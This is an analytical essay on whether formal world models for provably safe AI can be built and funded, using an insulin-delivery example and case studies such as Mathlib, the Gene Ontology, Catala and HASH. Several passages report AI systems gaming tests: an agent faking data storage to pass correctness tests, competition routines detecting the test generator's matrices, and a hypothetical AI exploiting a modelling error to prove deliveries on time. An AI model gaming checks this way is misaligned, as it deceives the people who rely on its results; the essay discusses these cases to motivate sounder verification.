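In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro mainly answers that a proof needs only a range guaranteed to contain what actually happens, not an exact prediction. He calls such a range an enclosure, and the two-day delivery limit is an example.

Another participant objected that such bounds can grow until they are useless. Omohundro himself gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a crude method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. Likewise, if the insulin model records only that each gap between deliveries is at most 9 days, its limit for ten gaps in a row is 90 days. The true maximum is 72 days, because the van keeps to a weekly timetable and a late visit does not postpone the next one. Omohundro expects better theorem provers to use such connections, but his critic replied that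 tracking all of them takes exponentially more time.

For large neural networks, Omohundro would avoid the problem by allowing the AI to act in a dangerous setting only if it produces a simple program or plan with a proof of safety. His critic thought applying this rule to every dangerous use would make such systems hopelessly uncompetitive. Their disagreement depends on how much useful work can take the form of a simple plan. A delivery schedule already does, unlike a negotiation with a supplier.

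Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested narrower questions than the ones Dickson attacked. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a list requires a model of the machine and the list, but no simulated human body. Dickson's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, but it does apply to another example in the same paper, in which an AI system would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful use of any given sequence stays below a set level.

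To deal with doubt about the model, they also suggest putting a probability of error into the guarantee, monitoring the assumptions during use, and approving a system for a limited period, then verifying it again before renewal. If the insulin model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong each day, it has about a 99.3% chance of being right throughout a one-week schedule. The weekly risks still add up over the year, but the dispatcher can correct the model before each renewal.

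They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would be evidence that accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do and rest on a model that people can inspect. They are right that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and writing those assumptions down is an advantage, but it does not make them easier to check.

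Complexity and missing data rule out a general model, at least for now, because it would have to cover things nobody can usefully bound, such as what people might do after reading a chatbot's answer. For a scheduler, they only limit the scope, because the relevant data are stock levels and delivery times. The argument about symbols makes any guarantee conditional rather than absolute, and inspection would always be needed, but neither is a reason to reject a model of cool boxes.

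### Paying for answers to a list of questions

A funder could set a finish line by commissioning answers to particular questions instead of a model of "the world". The project would be complete when its models answered those questions to an agreed standard, and progress would be the share of questions answered. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a similar way of organising a formal library, in which contributors choose the results they want and work backwards to the definitions they need.

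Ben Goldhaber and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the sceptic who objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, made a bet whose terms are a ready-made acceptance test. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would make one. For Goldhaber to win, somebody must have a formally verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the design must allow at least 1,000 different keys. Experts who have seen the design must then have tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027. One reader asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts would count as a pick. The bettors agreed to let an arbiter settle disputes.

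This is a good test because it requires both a proof and an attempt to break the real object. It is also fairly quick, since people can attack a lock many times in an afternoon. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10% because he had seen no relevant project start, which suggests a lack of people attempting it more than a technical failure.

The insulin service needs a different test, because winter comes only once a year. The question might be whether, under a given schedule, any patient in the city could run out of usable doses in the next 28 days. The funder would withhold one winter's records from two depots and accept the model only if it met four conditions:

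- A proof assistant checks the proof that the schedule is safe.
- The model allows for every delay, breakdown and change of prescription in the withheld records.
- The verifier rejects schedules in which the funder has planted a fault, such as a patient missing from the list.
- The model approves at least one schedule that the existing vans can carry out. Otherwise a team could pass by allowing for every conceivable disaster and rejecting everything.

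Acceptance would lapse after a year, or earlier if the supplier changed. The test would catch a carelessly built model but could not show that its failure rate was very low. Two depots over 90 days provide 180 days of records. Even if the delivery limit held on all of them, the funder could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one day in 60. That rate is far higher than one in 1,000, so monitoring would have to continue after payment.

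A list of questions can also leave out something important. Krentsel and colleagues asked an AI agent to speed up a program that stores and returns data. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did so by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program store the data it was given. An insulin contract could similarly omit the dialysis patients whose vans the scheduler takes. The funder would have to add questions as such omissions were discovered, with the help of dispatchers, nurses and others who would rely on the answers.

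## Who would use a formal model of the world

A funder can't draw up a list of questions unless somebody wants the answers, and the models will go out of date if nobody keeps paying to maintain them. Mathematicians ran into this problem thirty years ago, even though correctness is much easier to test in mathematics than in a model of insulin deliveries.

### A library that mathematicians did not need

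*The QED Manifesto* (1994) proposed a computer system that would contain all important mathematical knowledge and check every proof mechanically. It appeared anonymously, although Bob Boyer, a specialist in automated proof, was one of the main people behind it. The plan called for hundreds of mathematicians and leadership from research agencies. It also described a use outside mathematics, in which an industrial designer would take parts of the system and build a formal model of, say, a new airliner and its interaction with "a formalization of the external world".

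The manifesto was much less clear about why anyone would do the work. It considered the objection that mathematicians would have no incentive to help because formal proof is tedious. It replied that a tenth of one per cent of them would probably be enough, and that some people enjoy getting every detail of a hard theorem right. The main motive was perhaps cultural, and the manifesto compared the system to the pyramids. Industrial designers had a more practical reason to want it, but would have had to wait until the library covered the mathematics used to design airliners.

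Two workshops followed, in 1994 and 1995, after which discussion dwindled. In *Twenty Years of the QED Manifesto*, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk (2016) concluded that in the most obvious sense the QED project "did not succeed at all", though it did bring separate research groups together.

Freek Wiedijk (2007), in *The QED manifesto revisited*, mainly blamed QED's lack of progress on the small number of people working on formalisation, partly because it had no "killer application". After a lot of hard work, a mathematician has files that look like computer programs but have no immediate use. The theorem is now certain, but little is gained because the informal version was already understandable. He also thought formal proofs looked too unlike real mathematics to attract mathematicians. He wanted a small team that did not count on other people to do the work, a better proof assistant, and a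 library that stayed well organised despite many contributors. He estimated that formalising undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than 100 person-years.

Much of this has since happened. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 770 contributors to Lean's main library. Only 28 maintainers can accept contributions, which keeps the library coherent. Formal proofs still look like program code, but the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians have embraced Lean more widely than any earlier proof assistant. Formalisation also now has a killer application in checking AI-generated proofs, which are produced faster than people can referee them. Rothgang's slides even claim that AI-generated mathematics is trustworthy only once it has been formalised.

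Mathlib began in 2017, though, years before AI companies took much interest in it. So a formal library can grow for a long time without customers if enough people enjoy the work, and Rothgang gives "It's fun!" as one reason for formalising. Volunteers seem less likely to enjoy formalising the late-delivery clauses of supply contracts.

A library built this way also grows in the areas that interest its contributors. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) searched roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib's source files and found 13 on the accuracy and reliability of numerical methods, which engineers use every day.

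### Why nobody pays for the first nine-tenths

A proof needs all of its premises, so a model that covers most of a task may be nearly worthless to the person doing it. Suppose a depot's weekly schedule for delivering insulin depends on 50 facts and rules about vans, cool boxes, prescriptions and so on, and the model includes each one with probability c, independently of the others. Software can certify the schedule only if the model includes all 50, which has probability c⁵⁰. If each certified schedule saves the depot £200 in checking costs, a complete model would save it £10,400 a year.

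| Share of facts and rules covered | Chance of certifying a given week | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | £0 |
| 90% | 0.5% | £54 |
| 95% | 7.7% | £800 |
| 99% | 60.5% | £6,290 |
| 100% | 100% | £10,400 |

With nine-tenths of the work on the model done, the depot can expect to certify about one schedule every four years. No software company would write a scheduling tool for such a model, and the depot can't use the model without one. Investors would want to see users before funding the model.

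Sharing the cost should help, but each user would rather let another pay first. If the complete model costs £500,000, 200 depots together would recover the money in about three months, while a single depot would need 48 years. A single depot could pay for a much cheaper model of its own vans and contracts, which is usually the sensible choice. Cyc's customers made a similar choice when they paid for help with particular databases. But such a narrow model would be of little use to another depot and no use to a vaccine distributor.

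The example exaggerates the problem in some ways. Sensible builders would start with the rules that matter most often, and a dispatcher could check a few missing ones by hand. If each missing rule cost only £4 a week to check, the saving would rise in proportion to coverage, so a half-finished model would be worth half as much as a complete one. The value of an incomplete model therefore depends on whether people can fill the gaps cheaply. They often can when software only gives advice, but not when an AI system acts by itself overnight, which is the kind of use that safety proofs are for.

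### What the likely users have already

**Engineers** rely on simulation, physical tests and safety margins. A beam built for twice the expected load will survive quite a few mistakes in the model used to design it. A formal model would add bounds that hold for every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to simulate.

Simulation software may need such bounds soon. For more than five decades, engineers have trusted numerical software largely because experts wrote and reviewed it, but AI agents now write it faster than experts can review it. In the summer of 2026, entrants in a public competition, who were allowed to use AI agents, wrote fast routines to split a matrix into two simpler ones, a standard step in scientific computing. The winning routine ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which used NVIDIA's own routine, and passed all the competition's accuracy tests.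 Fountoulakis and colleagues then tried the top five routines on 1,050 test cases from the competition's own generator. The winner failed 155, the other four also failed some, and the baseline passed them all. A proved error bound would have been valuable only to people who wanted the extra speed, because the baseline already worked.

**Scientists** want explanations and predictions, which they test by experiment. A formal model would expose hidden assumptions and make it easier to combine results from different fields. But failed experiments often reveal bad assumptions, and few experiments are dangerous enough to require a proof of safety beforehand.

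**Insurers** price policies from past claims and, for hurricanes and floods, from simulations of thousands of possible years. They need to know the average loss and how large losses could be in a bad year. They do not need a guarantee that no claim will occur, and a customer with such a guarantee would have little reason to buy insurance. If their estimates are too low, they can raise premiums at renewal. Formal models might be more useful for new risks with no claims history, such as damage done by AI agents, but the insurer would also have no data to validate the model.

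**Regulators** use test results, inspections and technical standards. With a shared formal model, they could check a company's safety argument themselves instead of trusting its simulations. Unlike most potential users, they could also require companies to use the model, but only once someone has built it.

Courts mostly hear disputes about the facts or the meaning of a word, such as whether a driver took "reasonable" care, and a formaliser would have to settle such questions before writing anything down. Tax offices are better suited to a formal model because they apply the same arithmetic to millions of people and must treat equal cases equally. Most use ordinary software for this, which works until the law changes or someone finds a case the programmers overlooked.

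**AI developers** train and test their systems with benchmarks, simulated environments and human ratings. They are the likely users whose needs have changed most since 2025.

### Genes, diagnoses and benefits

Biologists have had a successful formal representation for over 25 years. Around 1998, the staff of three databases, for yeast, fruit flies and mice, began to build the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Biologists had been using several incompatible ones. An annotation links a gene to a term such as "DNA repair" and records the evidence. *March 2026 GO Release* (Gene Ontology, 2026) lists 38,560 terms and 8.9 million annotations, covering 5,557 species. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Gene Ontology has more than 159,000 citations and thousands of daily users.

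Most of them use it to make sense of long lists of genes. Suppose 400 of an organism's 20,000 genes, or 2%, have the annotation "DNA repair", and an experiment finds 200 genes that become more active after a drug treatment. By chance, about 4 of the 200 should be DNA repair genes. If there are 20, the drug is probably damaging DNA.

The Gene Ontology avoided the circularity because its builders were also its first users. According to *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the yeast database, curators from all three databases tried the terms on their own organisms, and the yeast team had annotated 1,700 genes by 2000. The ontology was useful from early on because a biologist can look up a single gene, and a list of 200 genes can be informative even if many of them are unannotated.

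The Gene Ontology's users can also tolerate errors. Pitarch and colleagues describe an early assessment which found that the developers had put practical usability before logical rigour, which made terms inconsistent. In one test of 2,500 human gene lists, only half gave stable results across versions of the ontology. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the consortium removed 4,173 terms in three years, about a tenth of the total. A biologist can follow up a doubtful result with an experiment, but a safety proof would need repair whenever a term it used was removed.

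The consortium has also published 1,571 models of how gene products affect one another, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. These are closer to a world model than a vocabulary is, because they record that one activity promotes or inhibits another, but they do not put bounds on the size of the effect.

Hospitals use SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of more than 350,000 clinical concepts. It defines many of them in a simple logic, so software can infer that viral pneumonia is a kind of lung infection. A search for patients with lung infections can then find those whose doctors recorded something more specific. Most hospitals adopted it because health authorities made it compulsory, rather than for its logic. The authorities wanted records that different hospitals could exchange and count. England's health service required family doctors to switch in 2018, and American rules require certified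 record systems to support it for listing patients' health problems. About 50 countries pay for its upkeep through an international non-profit organisation, with fees that depend on national wealth. Governments therefore both paid for the vocabulary's coverage and created its users. The result is a good ontology, but it can't predict whether a patient's pneumonia will get worse.

The closest examples to a full formal model come from law. OpenFisca, which French government economists started in 2011, is free software that calculates a household's taxes and benefits. A public website used it to tell people which benefits they could claim, and analysts use it to estimate who would gain or lose from a reform. Teams in other countries, including New Zealand, have written their own countries' rules for it. The rules are written in ordinary Python code, which is easy to test but not designed for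 proofs.

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues at the French research institute Inria presented in 2021, has more exact semantics. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and write the code for each article directly beneath its text. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later, so Catala lets programmers do the same. The team used a proof assistant to verify the main steps that turn Catala into executable code. When they formalised French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

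Tax and benefit law suits this treatment for reasons that Krentsel and colleagues identified for software in general and Fountoulakis and colleagues apply to numerical routines. Verification is easier if an authoritative document says what the right answer is, if the relevant part of the world has a stable formal boundary, or if a trusted implementation exists for comparison. A benefit calculation has an authoritative statute and takes a short list of inputs, such as income and the number of children. The insulin service, by contrast, has no document that determines how late a van will be. Each benefit is also a complete task, so a calculator for one is useful before anyone has formalised the next.

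### What pharmaceutical supply-chain staff wanted

HASH, a software start-up, has looked for users in an industry close to the insulin example, with funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Its *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports on more than 100 interviews it held during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies, mostly in biopharmaceuticals. HASH sells a platform for this kind of work and so has an interest in finding a need for it. Findings that go against that interest are therefore more credible.

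The interviewees had many problems that a model might solve. They had large planning systems, but held them together with spreadsheets and small home-made programs. They had written down little of the reasoning behind decisions, such as how to weigh one risk against another or when to bend a rule. Companies protected themselves with spare stock and padded delivery times, which work but are expensive. HASH cites an estimate that the pharmaceutical industry loses over $35 billion a year because products get too warm or too cold.

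Some companies were working towards supply chains that would largely run themselves, but many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term. They wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation, change it if necessary and then approve it. When they could not see the reasons, they often repeated the analysis by hand, even if the AI system had a low error rate, so the system added work instead of saving it.

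Getting usable data was the most consistent obstacle to trials. Some factory machines keep their data locally, suppliers may refuse to share theirs, and company rules often restrict what data can leave the building. Several firms were also replacing their main business software and had no time for experiments. HASH responded by offering pilot partners its platform for free and generating artificial data for prototypes. This helps a company start, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the model.

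HASH hopes to avoid the circularity by selling the work in stages that are each useful. A company would first combine its scattered data, then document its decisions, and then add monitoring and prediction. After that, an AI system would recommend actions with a safety proof, and automatic action would come last. This is a plausible way to pay for the early work. But the first stages do not require formal semantics, so a customer who is happy with a good warning system may stop there.

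The later stages would help show that an AI system's decisions avoid forbidden outcomes. In a later post on a site run by the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's Dei Vilkinsons gives the example of a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is slowly warming. The AI system can continue the journey, put the batch in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock from elsewhere. It should keep cost and waste low, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality check. A planner's spreadsheet can compare the costs, but it is much worse at showing that such a delivery stays impossible, or at least very unlikely, when a port closure, a broken machine and a surge in demand coincide.

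HASH models such cases with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens stand for things like batches or vehicles and move between places as events occur. An extended version also tracks quantities that change continuously and unpredictably, such as the temperature of a batch. HASH's platform already includes the software for this. HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026, which will be a better test of demand than interviews, where people can express interest without committing to anything.

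### AI agents and the companies that train them

Dalrymple now expects the users to be the leading AI companies, which he describes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) as "eager for new, challenging tasks" on which to train their next models. A proof checker can mark such tasks automatically. It is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass tests by handling only the cases they include.

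Fountoulakis and colleagues found this kind of cheating in four of the five leading entries in the matrix competition, which tried to recognise matrices made by the competition's generator and ran special code for them. One entry examined four matrices from a batch and, if they matched a familiar pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. Training an AI system on tests like these would reward it for finding such tricks.

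Demand for formal mathematics already exists. According to the history kept by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used Lean to check mathematical results in 2026. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, donated to the organisation in February, and Amazon's automated reasoning group made the largest donation in its history in July. These companies are the kind of users Wiedijk thought were missing, with money and an immediate use for formal proofs.

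Some of the demand is spreading to other subjects. Axiom, another AI company, announced a library of formal economic theory in June 2026, and a library for mathematical statistics appeared the same month. Aleksander and colleagues note that developers have used the Gene Ontology to train and check AI models. But a depot manager can't learn how real buyers behave from a formal theory of markets.

AI companies also have less reason than hospitals to pay for accuracy. To teach an AI system to plan deliveries and prove its plans safe, a company could invent a thousand cities with different vans, contracts and weather. Variety probably matters more for this training than an accurate model of a real city. The companies might therefore pay for formal languages, proof tools and artificial worlds but leave the expensive validation to others. They may not even pay for the tools, since ARIA intends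 to release its own as open source.

A mistake in the model would also make cheating possible again. If an artificial city lets vans arrive before they leave, an AI system under training can use this error to prove that its deliveries are never late. During training, the company can delete the faulty city and carry on, but a real depot would already have acted on the plan.

AI agents could also use formal models directly while they work, which should make incomplete models useful sooner. An agent can read a half-documented library and write its own tool, while a human dispatcher needs a finished one with a screen and a manual. Agents can also do some of the upkeep. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics in which agents find existing projects, add them and repair them when Mathlib changes. If an agent meets a gap in the insulin model, it can at least draft the missing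 rule, although somebody still has to find out whether the rule is true.

An agent doesn't particularly need a guarantee, however, because it can plan deliveries with a learned model or a quick simulation, and its plans will usually work. The people who must approve the plan or answer for its consequences do need one. HASH's interviewees are in that position when they redo an AI system's analysis by hand because they can't see how it reached its answer. If they could approve a machine-checked argument with a short list of assumptions in ten minutes instead of an afternoon, they would have a reason to want a formal model of their own supply chain, but still little reason to pay for a model of anyone else's.

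## What researchers gain and lose by building formal libraries

Universities pay many people to produce knowledge that nobody has offered to buy, so academics could in principle formalise parts of the world. But they have little career incentive to do so, because hiring and promotion committees mostly reward new results published under a few names. A formal library mostly restates results that other people established long ago, needs years of upkeep, and has so many contributors that it is hard to say who wrote it.

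### Three years on a hydraulics handbook

Suppose a civil engineer on a fixed-term university contract spends three years formalising a handbook of hydraulics, which engineers use to size pipes and channels. Much of the work is finding conditions that the handbook leaves to its readers' judgement. For example, the friction factor for smooth, orderly flow in a round pipe is 64/Re, where Re, the Reynolds number, is the water's speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the water's kinematic viscosity. The formula holds only when Re is below about 2,000. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has an Re of about 20,000, and the formula would underestimate its friction roughly eightfold. Any hydraulic engineer knows this limit, but the formal version includes it as a premise of the theorem, so a proof about this flow cannot use the formula by mistake.

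That would help someone writing a safety proof, but she also has to publish. *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* was founded for such work, but its *Aims and scope* excludes formalisations of known results that bring no new insight, and asks for papers relevant to mathematics. In a forum post titled *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Avigad (2024), who had just begun to help edit that journal, called it "not a good place to report on formalization per se". The *Journal of Formalized Reasoning* looks more promising, since its announcement on the Logic List mailing list invites significant formalisation efforts in any area, though its emphasis is on proof techniques. Editors of a hydraulics journal would probably ask what their readers would learn about water, which is very little, because the handbook was already right.

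Her best chance of publishing may be at a computer science conference on proof assistants. She could write 15 pages on the one clever thing she did, perhaps her treatment of units of measurement, but the rest of her three years' work would appear only as a link to the code.

If a researcher built a formal library about pipes, few people would cite her paper on it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) observes that very few mathematicians, engineers or scientists ever use a formal logic to do mathematics, and only some of those few care about pipes. People who used her library would import its files, which wouldn't add to her citation count.

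The committee deciding on a permanent post would therefore see one or two conference papers and a large repository, next to a rival's six papers on how rivers carry sediment. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) states the sceptical view bluntly: "A GitHub push is not a scientific submission". It objects to the flood of AI-generated proofs and argues that their makers should send somebody to a conference to explain the result and take questions. Our engineer could easily do that, but a committee short of time may not distinguish her repository from a machine's, or may ask why she didn't let a machine write it.

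### Evidence that the credit is missing

*Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) says that few mathematics departments have recently hired in formalisation or related areas, and that much of the research comes from technology companies and computer science departments. It adds that this is beginning to change, with courses on proof assistants at Imperial College London, Harvard and elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) warns that learning to formalise takes a lot of time and effort, and urges mathematicians with settled careers to take part actively and guide their students. These mathematicians also risk less by spending three years on work that a committee may ignore.

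AI may not change what hiring committees want. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that mathematics departments will look for contributions to human understanding, including original papers, and for skill in explaining mathematics to others. A library written for machines would therefore count for little without a good explanation for human readers.

These are informed opinions, but nobody seems to have counted how many formalisers lost a job this way. Studies of research software, which is also widely used and awkward to cite, come closer to measuring the problem. In a 2014 survey by Britain's Software Sustainability Institute, 69% of researchers said their work would be impractical without research software. Yet in the 90 biology articles that James Howison and Julia Bullard examined in 2016, only 31% to 43% of mentions of software included a formal citation.

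Juan Pablo Alperin and colleagues (2019) then studied what committees officially reward, using review and promotion documents from 129 American and Canadian universities. The documents gave considerable weight to traditional publications and citation measures. They mostly classed work for the public or the community as "service", which Alperin and colleagues call an undervalued part of academic careers. Maintaining a library would probably count as service too. The evidence comes from other kinds of work and doesn't show how many people the rules deter, but it all suggests that universities reward building a library less than publishing papers.

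### How Mathlib grew anyway

Mathlib is the best counterexample. In 2019, it had 140,000 lines of code, 73 contributors and 11 maintainers (*The Lean mathematical library*, 2019). *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reported 1.9 million lines and about 30 maintainers. When the library had about 2 million lines, Rothgang counted 650 contributors, almost nine times as many as in 2019 (*Growing mathlib*).

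Wiedijk doubted that a formal library could have many contributors and stay well organised, and wrote that he would believe in a Wikipedia-style solution "when I see it happening". Buzzard (2020) quoted Wiedijk's list of existing attempts in *QED manifesto revisited*, a post on the Lean community's forum. The list described the libraries of the proof assistants Mizar and Coq, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, as having many contributors but poor organisation, and HOL Light's library as well organised but with few contributors.

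Rothgang explains that Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to fit together. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, but it must be reviewed before it is added. Lean checks the proofs, and people then check what Lean can't, such as whether a definition is general enough and whether the result is in the right place. Anyone may comment and experienced reviewers may recommend acceptance, but only maintainers may accept a change. About 50 small programs called linters catch routine faults, from overlong lines to unused assumptions, so that reviewers can concentrate on design.

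Keeping a library coherent also means rewriting other contributors' work. Lean 4 could not run code written for Lean 3, so volunteers spent ten months translating about a million lines, with a program doing part of the job. They left more than 5,000 notes marking awkward workarounds, and about 1,500 of these remained in August 2025. This work kept the library usable but added no new theorems to anyone's record. The community once published the number of lines each contributor had written, but stopped, partly because someone who split up a large file got credit for every line in it.

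Review has become the main limit on growth. The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* showed 1,065 open pull requests in September 2024, and Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 a year later. Many of those were waiting for their authors or for another change. The Mathlib Initiative, a non-profit programme that supports the library, put the number awaiting review at about 300 and the median wait at about two weeks in its *Roadmap* for October 2025 to September 2026. Some contributors wait much longer. On 13 May 2026, the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* included definitions for tilings that had been in review for 100 days.

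Reviewers are scarce partly because checking someone else's lemma earns even less recognition than writing one. Baanen and colleagues say that many contributors are volunteers or work on Mathlib as a side project, and that most maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties. Turnover may matter too. In *mathlib growth*, Commelin (2021) noticed that the number of contributors was rising but the number of lines added each month was not, and suggested that an old contributor might be leaving for every new one who arrived.

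AI systems could not yet replace reviewers in an experiment reported in *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026). The experimenters collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which Lean could build, and asked AI systems which were ready to enter Mathlib. On a balanced sample of 1,000, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, approved nearly everything. It recognised 92% of the ready versions but only 12% of the unready ones, and its average of 52% is barely better than chance. The test may be a little unfair, since a version counted as unready if its author later revised it for any reason, however small, and more recent models may do better.

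### Would anyone do it for plumbing?

Mathlib's contributors had reasons to work without much formal credit, and some of those reasons would apply better than others to people formalising tax law or plumbing.

Some of the enjoyment of building formal libraries would carry over to formalising the world. Formalising is like solving a puzzle in which you can tell when you have finished, and tax law offers something similar because the statute determines the right answer. In plumbing, writing the equations is easier than finding out how much a particular valve wears in ten years, which takes a test bench and patience. Volunteers do record dull facts, such as the locations of fire hydrants and manhole covers on OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. But adding a hydrant takes a minute, needs no special training and produces a visible result, none of which is true of formalising a valve.

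It would be harder to build a community like Mathlib's around a project to formalise the world. Mathlib's reviewers can teach newcomers while checking their work because both have studied mathematics. A plumber and a tax lawyer have less to teach each other, and few people could review the parts of a model that involve both subjects. A model of insulin supply would have many parts that combine subjects in this way, since a single delivery depends on a cool box, a driver and a contract.

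Of the benefits researchers get from formalising mathematics, prestige would carry over least to formalising the world. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof of his, and *Nature* covered the result, according to the Simons Foundation. Plumbing has no theorem that would attract similar attention. In law, the first formalisation of a statute can be publishable computer science because the method is new, as it was for the team behind the Catala language. Formalising a fortieth statute with the same method would be just as useful to the people the statute affects, but it probably wouldn't be publishable.

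### Journals, citable entries and salaries

The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* is an attempt to give formalisers a recognised place to publish. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, it launched in April 2024 and published its first issue in July 2025. Its guidelines encourage reviewers to consider whether the work builds on existing libraries, whether others can reuse it and whether the code is readable. These criteria reward qualities that an ordinary mathematics journal would ignore. The journal is too new for there to be much evidence of how publishing in it affects hiring, and its scope still excludes the routine formalisation that makes up most of a library.

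Older libraries give more direct credit. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs works like a journal, with named authors for each entry, and Mizar's contributions appear as articles in the journal *Formalized Mathematics*. At 4.8 million and 3.7 million lines respectively, both libraries are larger than Mathlib was in 2025. But both were on Wiedijk's list of poorly organised libraries, and the credit system may be part of the reason. An author with a named entry has a reason to keep it separate, whereas Mathlib's maintainers need to split, rename and merge everyone's work.

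The Gene Ontology's founding article, from 2000, credits only its 20 authors, so curators who joined later gain nothing from its thousands of citations. As a compromise, the consortium publishes an update every few years that credits the people who have maintained the ontology, whether or not they own a particular term. A place in a long author list is worth less to someone competing for a lectureship than to a curator who already has a salary.

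Paying people directly avoids some of these difficulties. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* announced the gift that created the Mathlib Initiative. The Initiative planned a professional editorial team of research mathematicians and aimed to answer 90% of review requests within a week by September 2026. The tiling definitions show that some contributors were still waiting months in May, but one slow case is weak evidence about overall review times. The volunteer maintainers kept the final say over what enters the library. In *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025), Patrick Massot welcomed professional help with payroll, hiring and legal questions as "100% required", because nobody in the community was competent to do this work or willing to learn.

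Tau Ceti, another experiment, is a library launched in summer 2026 in which AI systems write and maintain all the formal mathematics while humans direct and review the plans. Keeping it separate from Mathlib may be wise, because Buzzard's impression in *sloplib* (2026) was that most Mathlib maintainers were "kind of horrified" at the idea of AI writing their library. If the experiment works, fewer people will have to spend years writing out known results. People will still have to choose what to formalise and judge whether the result is good, work that academic committees have not rewarded much either.

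Most of this doesn't apply to employees outside universities. Cyc's staff wrote axioms for decades without needing a journal to accept them. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib did for mathematics, and the people building it include staff of Amazon and Google DeepMind as well as academics. Academic credit can therefore explain why universities have not formalised the world, but not why companies and governments haven't hired people to do it. If a water company employed our hydraulics engineer, her manager would want to know which pipes the handbook had helped to size and whether that was worth three years' pay, and wouldn't care who had cited it.

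## Where the money for formal and predictive models goes

Research councils, companies and donors have all paid for formal mathematics, and investors have recently put billions of dollars into AI systems that predict how the physical world behaves. A formal world model shares features with both, but each kind of funder has its own reasons not to fund it.

### What a research grant can buy

The European Research Council (ERC) paid the full cost of ALEXANDRIA, a Cambridge project to formalise advanced mathematics in the proof assistant Isabelle. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists that cost as €2,430,140. This is close to the normal limit for such grants, which is €2.5 million over five years according to the VALIDATE Network, a research network that summarises the rules for applicants.

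The project began in September 2017 and was planned to last five years, but the pandemic extended it to six. Its leader, Paulson, describes the results in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023). He hired two researchers to formalise mathematics, a third to improve Isabelle and later a fourth, who helped build a search engine for its libraries. Students and interns also contributed. The team formalised everything it attempted, in number theory, combinatorics, analysis and set theory, and found a significant error in an early paper on quantum computing. It formalised two deep results in combinatorics in less than six months. Even so, Paulson concluded that the effort formalisation required was still the main obstacle for mathematicians.

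If a person-year cost about €100,000 including overheads, the ALEXANDRIA grant paid for roughly 24 of them. Cyc took at least 1,000, about 40 times as many. The money for 40 such grants exists, since the European Research Council awarded €838 million to 319 researchers in a single recent round. But it funds individual scientists to pursue their own ideas, and 40 separate projects would probably define shared terms such as "delivery" in incompatible ways. ALEXANDRIA's members proposed which theorems to formalise. That suited a project meant to find out what could be formalised, but few of them would have proposed working on the exceptions in a supply contract.

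The fixed term is also a poor fit, because a model of supply contracts would need upkeep long after the grant ran out. ERC applicants can request up to €1 million more for such things as equipment and field work, which could include thermometers for the cool boxes, but none of it can pay for staff, including anyone who would update the model.

### Why a company would struggle to sell the model

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and people who have not paid are hard to exclude. A formal model meets the first condition because copying a file costs almost nothing. It often meets the second too. Copyright may protect the model's text, but anyone who reads in it how fast a cool box warms up can write a new rule that gives the same rate.

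Even a company that could prevent all copying would collect only part of the model's value. Suppose a shared model would save 200 depots different amounts, spread evenly between nothing and £10,000 a year, for a total of £1 million. If the company has to charge every depot the same price, it earns the most by charging £5,000. Half the depots will pay that, which brings in £500,000. Those depots keep another £250,000 in savings, and the rest miss out on the remaining £250,000, although serving them would have cost nothing. If the model costs £700,000 a year to maintain, it is worth having, but the company loses £200,000 a year. Patients, and anyone who could reuse the model for vaccines, would also benefit without being customers.

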